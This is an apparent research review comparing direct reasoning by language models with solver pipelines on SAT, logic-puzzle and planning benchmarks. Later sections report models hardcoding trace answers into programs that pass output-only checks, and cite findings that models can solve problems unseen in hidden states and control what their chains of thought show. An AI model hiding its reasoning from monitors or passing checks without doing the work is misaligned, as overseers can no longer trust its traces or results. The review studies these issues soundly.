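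They turned the formulas into puzzles about ordering food. Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, so he is happy if the group orders nachos, orders ratatouille, or doesn't order pie. As a clause, this is nachos ∨ ratatouille ∨ ¬pie. The model has to choose an order that makes everyone happy or report that there isn't one. In a second version, the model receives the clauses directly as lists of numbers, so it acts as a simulated solver working from a correct formalization.

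The difficulty of a random formula depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. Each clause rules out one eighth of the possible assignments. With 10 variables there are 1,024 assignments, and with 20 clauses about 71 of them remain on average, so even a crude search will probably find one. With 100 clauses, almost no formula has a solution, and a search runs into contradictions quickly. In between, at about 43 clauses, only about three assignments remain on average, and many formulas have none. Large formulas go from nearly always having a solution to almost never having one at a ratio of about 4.27, and conventional solvers take longest around that ratio.

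GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios but also struggled in the hard region, where their accuracy fell to about 10%. Worked examples in the prompt did not help there. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the main comparison, also did worse in the hard region but was still more accurate there than the other models were in the easy regions.

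A model may do well at the extremes with little reasoning. It could notice that a puzzle is very long and guess that it has no solution, which would usually be right. In one printed example, GPT-4o or a similar model received 49 clauses, remarked that one would normally use a SAT solver, and returned the empty answer that stands for "no solution". That answer was correct, although the model had barely begun to search.

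R1's reasoning traces looked more like a real search than GPT-4o's did. R1 picked a value for a variable, followed the consequences, and went back when it hit a contradiction, whereas GPT-4o kept going without revising its choices. But R1 sometimes stopped before covering all the possibilities, overlooked a clause, or treated a value as settled after withdrawing it. A conventional solver does not make these planning and execution errors.

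In a separate experiment, Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate the food puzzles into clauses and passed them to the solver MiniSAT. Accuracy was close to 100% at every ratio. Without the solver, the model did much worse. Giving it the clauses instead of the story made no significant difference, so its difficulty was evidently in solving the puzzles, not translating them.

The inequality predicts this result. The puzzles follow a fixed template, and the researchers say that a simple program could translate them, so f is close to 1 and a simulated solver has almost no translation errors to make up for. The experiment is therefore a fair test of solving, though the translation is easy. GPT-4 Turbo with MiniSAT scored as high in the hard region as anywhere else, which illustrates how little a pipeline's score can reveal about the model's own search.

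### Reasoning models in 2026

Hazra and colleagues stopped at 10 variables, but Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas. To reduce credit for lucky guesses, they paired each formula that had no solution with a near-copy that had one, made by flipping, replacing or deleting a small part of the original. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gets 50% of single formulas right but no pairs, and coin flips get 25% of pairs right.

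From 25 variables upwards, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy near 50% on single formulas. Under the stricter scoring, the models without reasoning training typically got fewer than 20% of the pairs right, fewer than coin flips would get, because they answered "satisfiable" so often. GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right at 25 variables.

At 50 variables, GPT-5's rate was 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished. The 35% must be a share of the pairs that finished, because with so few finished runs GPT-5 could not have got more than about 20% of all pairs right. If unfinished runs count as failures, its rate is at most 7%. MiniSAT had solved all of these formulas to label them.

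The decline seems to come from the difficulty of the search rather than from reading a long formula. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 still did well at 50 variables on 2-SAT, where each clause has two parts and fast methods exist that need no trial and error. However, 2-SAT and 3-SAT formulas differ in other ways too. The team also restated the 3-SAT formulas as problems about graphs and packing objects. Most models gave the same verdict on more than 80% of the restated problems, so changing the representation mattered less than one might expect.

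Other tests from 2026 also find strong models that eventually run out of steam. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models began to fail on satisfiability problems at the third level of difficulty, while GPT-5 Pro had a perfect record up to the sixth. *MathConstraint* (2026) includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without tools on automatically generated combinatorial problems. The table gives the percentage of answers that a verifier accepted, for problems with a solution and then for problems without one:

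| Model | Easy set | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85 / 95 | 62 / 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 / 88 | 46 / 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 / 90 | 45 / 38 |

All three are far better solvers than code-davinci-002, and their scores on the easy set are close. On puzzles as small as those in the older test sets, s may now be so close to 1 that translation errors determine whether an external or a simulated solver scores higher. On the full set, however, even GPT-5.5 failed on 38% of the problems that had a solution, so an external solver could do much better if the model could write the constraints correctly.

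## Solver pipelines compared with direct reasoning in recent models

Someone choosing a system usually faces a simpler question than the one about simulated solvers. Should the model write constraints for an external solver, or should it just read the problem and answer? Let d be the model's accuracy when it answers directly. With f and g as before, the pipeline scores higher when

f + (1 − f)g > d

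If wrong formalizations never lead to right answers, the pipeline scores higher than direct reasoning whenever the model's rate of translating problems correctly (f) exceeds its rate of solving them directly (d). Some recent comparisons have favored the pipeline and others direct reasoning, mainly because the problems, models and prompts affected f and d differently.

### Large searches and implicit meaning

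*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares a solver pipeline with direct reasoning, using GPT-4o for both. In the pipeline, GPT-4o wrote Prolog, or Python with a constraint or algebra library, and could try up to ten times if the code had a syntax error. GPT-4o was an old model when the paper came out in December 2025, and it was not trained as a reasoning model, so the pattern across problem types is more useful than the scores.

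| Test set | Chain of thought | Best pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 28.2% | 71.7% (Python) |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1% | 78.0% (Prolog) |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3% | 87.8% (Prolog) |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% (Prolog) |

GSM-Hard replaces numbers in GSM8K problems with large ones. In GSM-Reversed, the model is given the answer and must find one of the original quantities. In EntailmentBank, it must combine stated facts step by step to reach a hypothesis.

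The pipeline's advantage on ZebraLogic came from the larger puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models that answered directly, solved 10% of the puzzles with four houses and four attributes, and none with five of each. GPT-4o with Python solved 75% and 42.5% of those puzzles, respectively, but its accuracy fell to 12.5% on puzzles with six of each. With Prolog and five houses, accuracy fell from 75% to zero when the number of attributes rose from three to four. One more attribute shouldn't make translation impossible, so the Prolog programs were probably running out of time.

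EntailmentBank problems require little search, but their facts are in ordinary English and omit a lot of background knowledge. To formalize them, a model has to decide which phrases in different sentences mean the same thing and write down rules that any reader would take for granted. If it misses a match or a rule that the proof needs, the solver cannot complete the proof. A model that reasons in English can make the same connection without stating it.

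The prompts differed, however. The 71.7% on ZebraLogic came from a prompt with one worked example, in which each clue appears as a comment followed by the matching constraint. Without the example, GPT-4o scored 38.1% with Python and 28.9% with Prolog, the latter about the same as with chain of thought. Without guidance, GPT-4o tended to write code that went through the solution step by step, so it was doing some of the planning that the solver should have done. The EntailmentBank score came from a prompt without an example, so some of that 54-point deficit may be due to the prompt.

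### Logic puzzles without a solver in 2026

GPT-4o's 28.2% is far below what models can now score on ZebraLogic without a solver. In early 2025, o1 already scored 81.0%, more than GPT-4o scored with a solver at the end of that year.

The official ZebraLogic leaderboard is out of date as well. In June 2026 its best score was 91.7%, from o3-mini, a model released in January 2025. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) treats this as the previous best and reports 97.9% for a pipeline built on the 24-billion-parameter model Devstral Small 2. But in May 2026 the website LLM Stats, which collects scores on the puzzles by Lin and colleagues, already listed three models above o3-mini's score: Qwen3 VL 235B Thinking at 97.3%, LongCat-Flash-Thinking at 95.5% and Qwen3-235B-Instruct at 95.0%. The pipeline's score is 0.6 percentage points above the highest of these.

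None of those three is among the strongest models of late 2026, so 97.3% is probably a low estimate of what current models can do. With scores this high, ZebraLogic is no longer very useful for comparing the two approaches. A pipeline may still be worth using because it can let a much smaller model match the large ones. The same pipeline with gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of the puzzles in ZebraExtreme, a harder set. Direct scores from the best current models on ZebraExtreme would be far more informative than another result on ZebraLogic.

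### Calendars, trips and meetings

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested models on problems closer to everyday planning: finding a meeting time when everyone is free, ordering a trip around the available flights, and planning a day of visits to friends across a city. They also included ZebraLogic puzzles. They used 100 problems of each type to test four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5) and two models without reasoning training (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B).

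Each model attempted the problems by answering directly, by writing a Python program, and by writing code for the Z3 solver. In some runs, it could revise its code up to five times if the code crashed or found no plan. According to the abstract, direct reasoning beat formalization in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem type. The figures in the body are 12 of 16 for the reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the other two, which add up to 16, not 15. Either way, direct reasoning won most of the comparisons for the reasoning models and about half for the others.

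Python also beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations, even though Z3 is designed for constraints and a Python program usually has to include the search too. Amonkar and colleagues point out that models are trained on far more Python, which seems to have outweighed the extra work of writing the search.

Formalization also got much worse as problems grew. With Python and revisions, accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations was less than half as high on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. The researchers had expected formalization to lose less accuracy than direct reasoning, because the number of constraints to write grows with the length of the problem, while the number of possible plans grows much faster. In theory, this should lower d much faster than f.

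To find out why, the researchers read 80 failures by Qwen3 and GPT-5 in which the code ran but gave a wrong plan or none. Most of them, including 95% of Qwen3's, involved a constraint the model had written incorrectly. For example, one program for the meeting problems set a meeting time to 9:16 instead of 9:18. Missing constraints were much less common, although the paper's conclusion lists them as a main cause. As with Logic-LM, error messages did little to fix programs that ran but returned a wrong answer.

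Compounding errors help to explain the decline. If a model writes each constraint correctly with probability 0.98, independently, it gets all of them right 82% of the time with 10 constraints but only 55% of the time with 30. A solver can still return a valid plan by luck when a constraint is wrong, but this becomes less likely as the number of constraints grows.

Direct reasoning did best on trip planning, where it consistently beat formalization. One sample problem allows seven days for a trip with four days in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, which add up to nine. The trip fits only if a day of travel counts towards both cities, with Madrid on days 1 to 4, Dublin on days 4 to 6 and Tallinn on days 6 and 7. The problem never states this rule, although the overlapping dates in the sample answer format suggest it. If a model writes "one city per day" into its formalization, the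 problem has no solution. Amonkar and colleagues don't offer unstated rules as an explanation for the gap, but that explanation fits the EntailmentBank result.

The prompts may also have lowered the pipelines' scores. They contained one example of the output format, no example of a formalization, and an instruction to work out a general method before writing code. He and Wang's results suggest that a good example can make a large difference. Some programs only printed an answer that the model had already worked out, so the "pipeline" scores in this study include some direct reasoning.

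### Longer proofs and irrelevant facts

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...*, removed some of the differences between earlier experiments by allowing one attempt only. The model could not vote among several answers or revise a formalization. If its formulas were invalid, the system picked an answer at random. The table gives accuracy without and then with a solver:

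| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.43 → 98.66 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.40 → 98.66 | 100 → 100 | 99.67 → 98.67 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96.87 → 98.61 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99.33 |
| GPT-5 | 98.60 → 98.66 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99.56 |

In 2023, Logic-LM improved on GPT-4's chain of thought by about 12 points on both ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction. A solver can add almost nothing to these newer models' scores. On ProofWriter, the four pipelines have nearly the same score, as they would if all four failed on the same eight of the 600 problems. The eight are probably not all mislabelled, because GPT-5 scored 99.57% without a solver when the prompt included worked examples. When scores are this high, a pipeline's remaining errors may come from its formal language or its conversion software rather than from the model.

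To get away from the ceiling, Wang and colleagues generated new problems that needed up to 17 steps of inference:

| Steps needed | Direct reasoning | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

The overall figures overstate how well both approaches handled long proofs. Of the 300 longest problems, 119 had the answer "uncertain", and both approaches got nearly all of those right. On the other 181, which could be proved or disproved, direct reasoning was right 36% of the time and the pipeline 57%. A system that fails to find a proof answers "uncertain", so it can do well on the uncertain problems without being good at proofs.

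The pipeline got only two of the uncertain problems wrong. If many of its formalizations had failed to run, random guesses would have produced many wrong answers on those problems, so nearly all the formalizations must have run. The usual failure was therefore a missing link that left the solver unable to finish the proof. Wang and colleagues found that models had trouble using the same predicates consistently across a long problem.

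Irrelevant material hurt direct reasoning more than it hurt the solver pipeline. The researchers took problems that needed 6 to 9 steps and added rules and facts that led to unrelated conclusions. As they added more, direct accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.0%, and the pipeline's fell from 86.7% to 83.7%. Adding copies of the facts and rules with different names had little effect on either.

These problems may favour the solver in one way and direct reasoning in another. The researchers generated the logic first and then had a model put it into English, which could make the English unusually easy to translate back. They therefore describe the solver's advantage as an upper bound. They also discarded any problem on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, which removed some faulty problems but probably also some that were hard to solve directly.

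In one direct-reasoning error, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that a character called Bob was green, then concluded that he was not white because things typically have one main colour. That assumption was not in the problem, and the right answer was "unknown". Filling in unstated assumptions makes direct reasoning good at EntailmentBank and trip planning, but it causes mistakes on problems that are meant to be taken literally.

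### Problems with implausible wording

If a model reasons from the stated premises, swapping the nouns should not affect its answers. "All dogs are mammals" and "all dogs are teapots" have the same logical form. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* describes a test of this on 81 FOLIO problems, each with an implausible version that had the same answer. The researchers compared chain of thought with the LINC pipeline, taking a majority vote over ten attempts for both. The table gives accuracy on the original and then the implausible versions:

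| Model | Chain of thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.65 → 61.73 | 60.49 → 56.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.59 → 72.84 | 60.49 → 55.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.65 → 86.42 | 66.67 → 66.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.59 → 90.12 | 69.14 → 66.67 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.89 → 90.12 | 70.37 → 74.07 |

The pipeline was steadier than chain of thought, with accuracy that never changed by as much as five points, but it was also less accurate. Even the two models whose chain of thought got much worse on the implausible problems solved more of them with chain of thought than with the pipeline. The other three models had no real trouble with the implausible wording, so chain of thought is not always fragile in this way. With only 81 problems, each one is worth more than a percentage point, so the test could easily have missed small effects.

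The pipeline's steady score is weak evidence about the model's reasoning. Prover9's result doesn't depend on whether a predicate is called Mammal or Teapot, so the wording could affect the score only through translation. The results are useful evidence about parsing, since they suggest that these models can translate implausible sentences about as well as ordinary ones.

Many of the pipeline's errors involved predicates that overlapped in meaning. If one formula mentions Dog and another CuteDog, the prover cannot infer that a cute dog is a dog, and it may return "uncertain" for a conclusion that any reader would accept. To improve the translations, the researchers had the model explain each sentence before formalizing it. On the 204 problems in FOLIO's validation set, this raised average accuracy across the five models from 59.0% to 64.6%, still below the 70.1% for chain of thought.

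### Why some models do badly with a solver

A solver can only help a model that can formalize problems for it. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* presents a system in which the model identifies the type of problem, chooses one of four solvers, and writes a formalization for it. On a mixture of five test sets, GPT-4o scored 92.1% with this system and at most 75.1% without a solver. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 8.0% with the system, although it could score 48.7% without a solver. Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models scored 12.6% and 26.2% with the system, and 60.8% and 56.0% without it.

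Formalizations that were not valid code caused 60–80% of the smaller models' errors. The general-purpose Qwen model identified the right kind of problem 97.7% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o, so it could usually choose the right solver but often failed to write valid code for it. Training the small models on about 5,000 examples, with formalizations by GPT-4o, raised their three scores to 41.0%, 50.1% and 59.6%. Only the third, from the Qwen model specialised for coding, was higher than the same model's score when answering directly.

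Small models can do well with solvers. Wang and colleagues had models write ordinary first-order logic, which a conventional program then converted to each solver's syntax. With this setup, more than 90% of Qwen3 4B's formalizations that ran gave the right answer on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. The 97.9% on ZebraLogic came from a 24-billion-parameter model, which is also small by current standards.

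Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, found a similar dependence on familiarity across 66 tasks. Most models did better in plain text than when they wrote Python, Z3 or constraint code, and small models lost the most accuracy. The exception was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, which did well in every format. GPT-4o's best format varied with the task: text for family relationships and GSM8K, Z3 for spotting formal fallacies, and constraint code for the law-school puzzles. Training Qwen2.5 7B on solutions in constraint code raised its accuracy in that format by 28.1 points, which suggests that the model had mainly lacked practice.

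### Reconciling the results

The inequality at the start of this section accounts for most of the apparent conflicts. Four things differed between the experiments, and they move f and d in different ways:

| Change | Effect on correct formalization (f) | Effect on direct accuracy (d) |
|---|---|---|
| More search | Falls, because there is more to translate | Usually falls faster |
| More implicit meaning | Falls sharply | Falls less |
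| Stronger model | Rises | Rises, often close to 100% on older tests |
| Better prompt for formalizing | Rises | No change |

He and Wang found a large advantage for the solver pipeline on ZebraLogic, where the puzzles require a big search and the clues state every constraint. Their model was weak at direct reasoning, and the prompt gave it a good example of a formalization. Amonkar and colleagues mostly used models with strong direct reasoning, gave them no such example, and included trip-planning problems with an unstated rule. Given these differences, it is not surprising that the two studies disagreed. Nobody seems to have varied all four factors in one experiment, so how much each contributes is uncertain.

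If a model scores higher with a solver than by reasoning directly, it translates the test problems better than it solves them. It may still reason well, since it could solve nearly all of them and translate slightly more. A model that scores lower with the solver may still reason poorly and be even worse at writing Prolog. The direct score is better evidence of the model's own reasoning than the pipeline's score or the gap between the two, though it doesn't separate parsing from planning and execution.

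A pipeline's score can mislead most when it is used to compare models. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-nano got 98.8% on ProofWriter and 99.6% on PrOntoQA by direct reasoning, but only 45.0% and 59.0% with a solver. If every wrong formalization failed to run, those pipeline scores would mean that about 18% of its formalizations were correct and the rest of its answers were guesses. Someone who saw only the pipeline scores would conclude that the model could hardly reason.

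He and Wang found that CodeLlama 13B scored 22.1% on GSM8K using chain of thought, compared with 94.6% for GPT-4o. But with a constraint solver and one example, CodeLlama 13B solved 35.2% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, more than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved without a solver.

These are extreme cases, and the two kinds of score often agree. Amonkar and colleagues report that the better direct reasoners among their six models were often the better formalizers too. That is some evidence of convergent validity, but the sample is very small, and we would expect a generally stronger model to do better at both. Among models that write formal code fluently, a pipeline's score may be a fair guide to which ones reason best. But it would have been a very poor guide to GPT-5-nano's reasoning, which we can tell only because the model was also tested directly.

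## When the model solves the problem before writing the program

Comparisons between a pipeline and direct reasoning assume that the model solves the problem itself only when it reasons directly. Reasoning models blur this difference because they write a long trace before the program and can solve the problem there. Amonkar and colleagues noticed this in their study of calendars, trips and meetings. They read 160 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which were told to write a program. Fewer than half of R1's traces and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about code, and in most of the others the model was trying to solve the problem. R1 once worked out a whole trip in its trace and then wrote a program that contained the itinerary but no constraints and no search.

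A follow-up paper, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), studied how often this happens, whether the program uses the answer from the trace, and what would prevent it.

### Labelling the traces and the programs

The researchers took 100 problems from each of four test sets: scheduling a meeting, planning a day of visits to friends, ZebraLogic, and BlocksWorld, a planning task in which the model has to restack blocks. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B formalized every problem twice, once in Python, where the model also has to write the search, and once in a declarative language, where the program only describes what counts as a solution and a solver finds one. The declarative language was PDDL, a planning language, for BlocksWorld and Z3 for the other test sets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used only one language per test set because the model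 behind its API changed during the study. This produced 2,000 traces in total. The Python and Z3 prompts already instructed the model to write a program that solves the problem instead of solving it in prose.

A passage counts as solving if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns. In the slot puzzle, "F can only be 2" counts as solving, while "each person gets a variable from 1 to 3" only defines the variables. Interpreting an ambiguous clue doesn't count unless the model chooses a reading by solving the puzzle under each one.

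Each program got a label for how much of its answer came from the trace. Suppose the trace has already arrived at Dana, Fay, Eli:

- **Hardcoded.** The program prints "Dana, Fay, Eli" and computes nothing.
- **Partly fixed.** The program sets F to 2, because the trace worked that out, and searches only for D and E.
- **Steered.** The program searches under all the constraints, but the model has arranged the search so that it returns the answer from the trace. This matters only if several answers fit. If Fay is merely not first, Dana-Eli-Fay and Dana-Fay-Eli both fit, and a steered program would try Dana-Fay-Eli first because the trace had settled on it.
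- **Independent.** The program states the original constraints and searches for the whole order.

The traces were too long to label by hand, so another language model, Gemma 4 31B, did most of the labelling. It agreed with a human annotator, who had not seen its labels, on 103 of 110 paragraphs. The check on the program labels was weaker. Gemma agreed with the reference label on 57 of 60 programs, but a second model wrote 20 of those reference labels, and the annotator saw Gemma's evidence before deciding on the other 40.

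### Solving that the program repeats

The judge found some solving in 85% of the traces. This is weak evidence by itself, because one flagged passage was enough for a trace to count, and the traces averaged 186 passages. If the judge wrongly flagged one passage in a hundred, independently, it would find solving in 1 − 0.99^186, or about 85%, of traces of that length that contained none. Such errors are unlikely to explain the result, though, because solving took up 24% of all the reasoning tokens, and in 77% of the traces the solving passages stated a complete answer.

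In one example, GPT-OSS had to find half an hour when Emily, Melissa and Frank were all free. In its trace, it went through their calendars, ruled out everything except 9:00 to 9:30, and gave that as the answer. It then wrote a program that encoded the calendars, stepped through the day minute by minute and printed the same slot.

Most of the programs repeated the work in this way. Of the 1,791 that ran, 1,628 were independent, and the other 163 (9%) took at least part of their answer from the trace. When an independent program and its trace both gave a complete answer, the answers were identical 88% of the time.

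The models also spent more tokens on the repeated work as the problems grew, at least on two of the test sets. The solving in an average trace rose from 3,873 tokens for the smallest third of the visit-planning problems to 10,971 for the largest third, and from 532 to 4,148 on ZebraLogic. Large searches are the main reason to have a solver, so the models duplicated its work most on the problems where leaving that work to the solver would have helped them most.

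### When the answer in the trace is wrong

The table gives the number of programs of each kind, and how often a program was right when its trace had reached a complete but wrong answer:

| Program | Programs that ran | Right when the trace was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

The zero for hardcoded programs is true almost by definition, since a program that prints a wrong answer is wrong. In the last row, independent programs recovered from about a third of the errors, but in 37 of the 84 cases they computed the same wrong answer as the trace. A misread constraint, like the reversed clue in the slot puzzle, would explain this, because it would lead the trace and the solver to the same wrong answer. Amonkar and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge may have missed some subtler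 borrowing.

When the trace was right, all four kinds of program were right at least 93% of the time, and all 26 hardcoded programs passed. So an evaluation that checks only the output can't distinguish a program that searches for an answer from one that prints a finished answer, which no solver has checked against the constraints.

Hardcoding was rare, and 40 of the 47 cases came from GPT-OSS writing Python programs to plan visits. In one case, the visitor starts at Nob Hill at 9:00, waits until 10:58, and travels 17 minutes to the Presidio to meet Robert at 11:15. The model had already worked out these times in its reasoning trace, and its program only printed four prewritten sentences.

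### Does solving help a model formalize?

Working through a problem could plausibly improve the formalization. A model that knows the answer might notice, for example, that one of its constraints rules that answer out. To test this, the researchers compared different attempts at the same problem, adjusting for the model, the test set and the language. They found no clear association. When the share of the trace spent solving was ten percentage points higher, accuracy was 0.7 points higher (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). BlocksWorld was an exception, with accuracy 4.7 points higher (95% interval 0.4 to 8.3).

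Programs that followed a trace with no solving were also right less often than those that followed a trace with some, by 9 points. Most of this gap came from crashes, which occurred in 25% of the programs with no solving and 12% of the others. Perhaps working through an example helps a model write code that runs. It is also possible that a model both skips the solving and makes more coding mistakes when it reasons little about a problem.

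The choice of language affected the amount of solving more than the choice between GPT-OSS and Qwen did. When these two models planned visits, solving took up 38% of the average trace in Python and about half that share in Z3. Z3 chooses the order of the visits itself, whereas in Python the model has to write a search over possible orders, and it often worked out a good order in its trace as well. The gap on BlocksWorld was nearly as large, but the PDDL prompt for that task also supplied a reference file describing the start and the goal, which may have left the model with less to work out.

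### Warnings, batches and placeholders

The researchers then tried to reduce how much the model solved before writing the program, which better tests whether formalizing depends on solving. They wrote two warnings to add to the prompt. One was against working out the answer and then writing code that only prints it. The other was against doing any calculation with the given values before writing the program. Both used a word problem about hourly pay to show what was and wasn't allowed.

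The warnings removed about a quarter of the solving, reducing its share of the average trace from 20% to between 14% and 15%, and accuracy did not change. Nearly all the DeepSeek and Qwen traces that had contained some solving still did. GPT-OSS's hardcoded visit-planning programs fell from 40 to 0 with the first warning and to 1 with the second, but its partly fixed programs on that task rose from 11 to 15 with the first and fell to 7 with the second. These partly fixed programs calculated the times but used an order of visits that the model had chosen in its trace.

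With batching, the model gets five problems in one prompt and writes five programs. It can design the formalization once, but would have to solve each problem separately. The tokens spent on solving fell by 62% per problem, but the rest of the reasoning shrank about as much, so solving still took up nearly the same share of the trace. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points overall, and by 15 to 26 points on ZebraLogic.

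Replacing the values in each problem with placeholder names worked much better. In a scheduling problem, for example, Person2 might have meetings on Day1 from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6. The researchers shuffled the numbers in the names, so T3 can be earlier than T2. The program receives a table of the real values only when it runs. A model can still write the rule that a meeting must not overlap with anyone's busy times, but it can't work out which slot is free.

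With placeholders, solving fell 97%, from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. The share of traces with any solving fell from 94% to 15%, and even that is probably too high, since a human reader agreed with the judge on only four of ten flagged passages. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 5.9, so a loss of more than about half a point is unlikely. GPT-OSS improved the most, from 66% to 82% when planning visits in Python. Placeholders fixed 28 of its failures there, and in 13 of those the original program had taken its answer from the trace. But placeholders made Qwen's reasoning 54% longer, and the longest traces that the researchers read dealt with values the program might receive, such as an interval ending at 24:00.

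This is good evidence that models can formalize these problems without solving them, but it comes from two models and two of the test sets, scheduling and visit planning. The values in those problems are easy to separate from the structure, unlike in the slot puzzle. "Person1 is before Person2, and Person3 is neither first nor last" is as easy to solve as the original, because all the clues that settle the order remain. Logic grid puzzles pose the same problem, and the researchers did not try placeholders on them, so it is still unknown whether models can formalize such puzzles equally well without solving them.

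### How the model's solving affects the score

The model had usually reached a complete answer before it wrote the program, so critics cannot conclude that it did no solving. Premise 1 of their argument was that the external solver does the planning and execution. For most of these programs, the printed answer did come from a fresh search, but in Python the model had written the search procedure, so some of the planning was still its own.

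Defenders of pipelines can't use the score to measure how often the model solves the problem before writing the program, because the score can be far too low. When Qwen formalized the ZebraLogic puzzles in Z3, its traces contained the right solution for at least 91 of the 100 puzzles, but only 59 of its programs gave the right answer. Another 38 programs produced no output, usually because they called Z3 functions that don't exist. On visit planning with Z3, at least 54 traces contained a correct plan, but only 27 programs produced one.

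In other cases, the score partly reflects the model's own solving. GPT-OSS scored 66% at planning visits in Python, but 40 of its 100 programs only printed a plan already in its reasoning trace. Comparing that 66% with the model's direct-reasoning score would therefore partly compare direct reasoning with itself. Hiding the values behind placeholders avoids this, which is useful if the score is meant to reflect formalizing alone.

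These figures come from three open-weight models, and each model attempted each problem once per setting. Amonkar and colleagues left out closed models such as Claude and GPT-5 because their developers share at most summaries of the reasoning, which don't show how much of the problem the model solved before writing the program. The strongest models may solve more or less beforehand than these three did.

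### Solving that the model does not write down

Even a full trace shows only the solving that the model wrote out. A model can also work out all or part of an answer in its hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally as it produces text. According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), reasoning models form answers this way before stating them, though the effect is weaker on harder tasks. This suggests that unwritten solving is a greater concern for a three-person puzzle than for a grid of six houses.

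The concern is growing, however. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reasoned better without a written chain of thought when their base models had lower perplexity, meaning they had learned to predict text better in initial training. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. Better text prediction is a central aim of initial training, so a trace that shows no solving will probably become weaker evidence that the model did none.

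OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what appears in their chains of thought. A model warned not to solve the problem in prose might therefore do less solving, or it might do the same amount and write less of it down. Accuracy did not change, so the scores don't help decide between these explanations.

The placeholder result is much less open to this doubt, because a model that has not seen the times in a calendar can't find a free half-hour, either in writing or in its hidden states. It could still choose an order of visits among the placeholders without writing it down, and the only sign of that would be a fixed order in the program.

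## Problems with unstated premises

Most of the test problems so far contain everything needed to solve them, but ordinary text rarely does. People fill the gaps without noticing, but a strict solver returns "unknown" when a necessary premise is missing. This helps explain why GPT-4o's pipeline did so badly on EntailmentBank. A model can supply the missing premises itself, but the score then depends partly on its background knowledge and the assumptions it makes.

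Cotnareanu and colleagues, whose reply to Xu and colleagues concerned fully specified problems, take an example of the other kind from a children's reading exercise. The text says that the arctic fox is brown in summer and that its coat turns white in winter. The claim to judge is that the coat turns white because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. Most readers reject this because they know that white surfaces reflect light. The text never mentions reflection, so its premises imply neither the claim nor its negation. (The formalization drops the word "because" and just lists the facts in the claim, so disproving "white absorbs the sun" is enough to disprove the whole.)

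### How ARGOS finds missing premises

Finding premises that would settle such a question is a form of abductive reasoning. Cotnareanu and colleagues built a system for it called ARGOS, which starts from premises already in logical form and works in rounds:

1. A SAT solver checks whether the premises, plus any rules added so far, prove the claim or its negation. If they do, ARGOS stops. If not, the solver returns the backbone, which is the list of all the basic facts, positive or negative, that the premises already imply.
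2. The model tries to answer in words. It writes five chains of thought, and ARGOS accepts the majority answer if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold. This kind of voting is called self-consistency. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 each round, so ARGOS becomes easier to satisfy.
3. If neither attempt succeeds, ARGOS picks one or two facts from the backbone and asks the model what they imply. It favours facts about the people or things that come up most often in the backbone.
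4. The model scores the resulting rule for plausibility and for relevance, using the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". If both scores exceed 0.3, the rule joins the premises and a new round begins. If no rule passes, ARGOS returns the majority answer.

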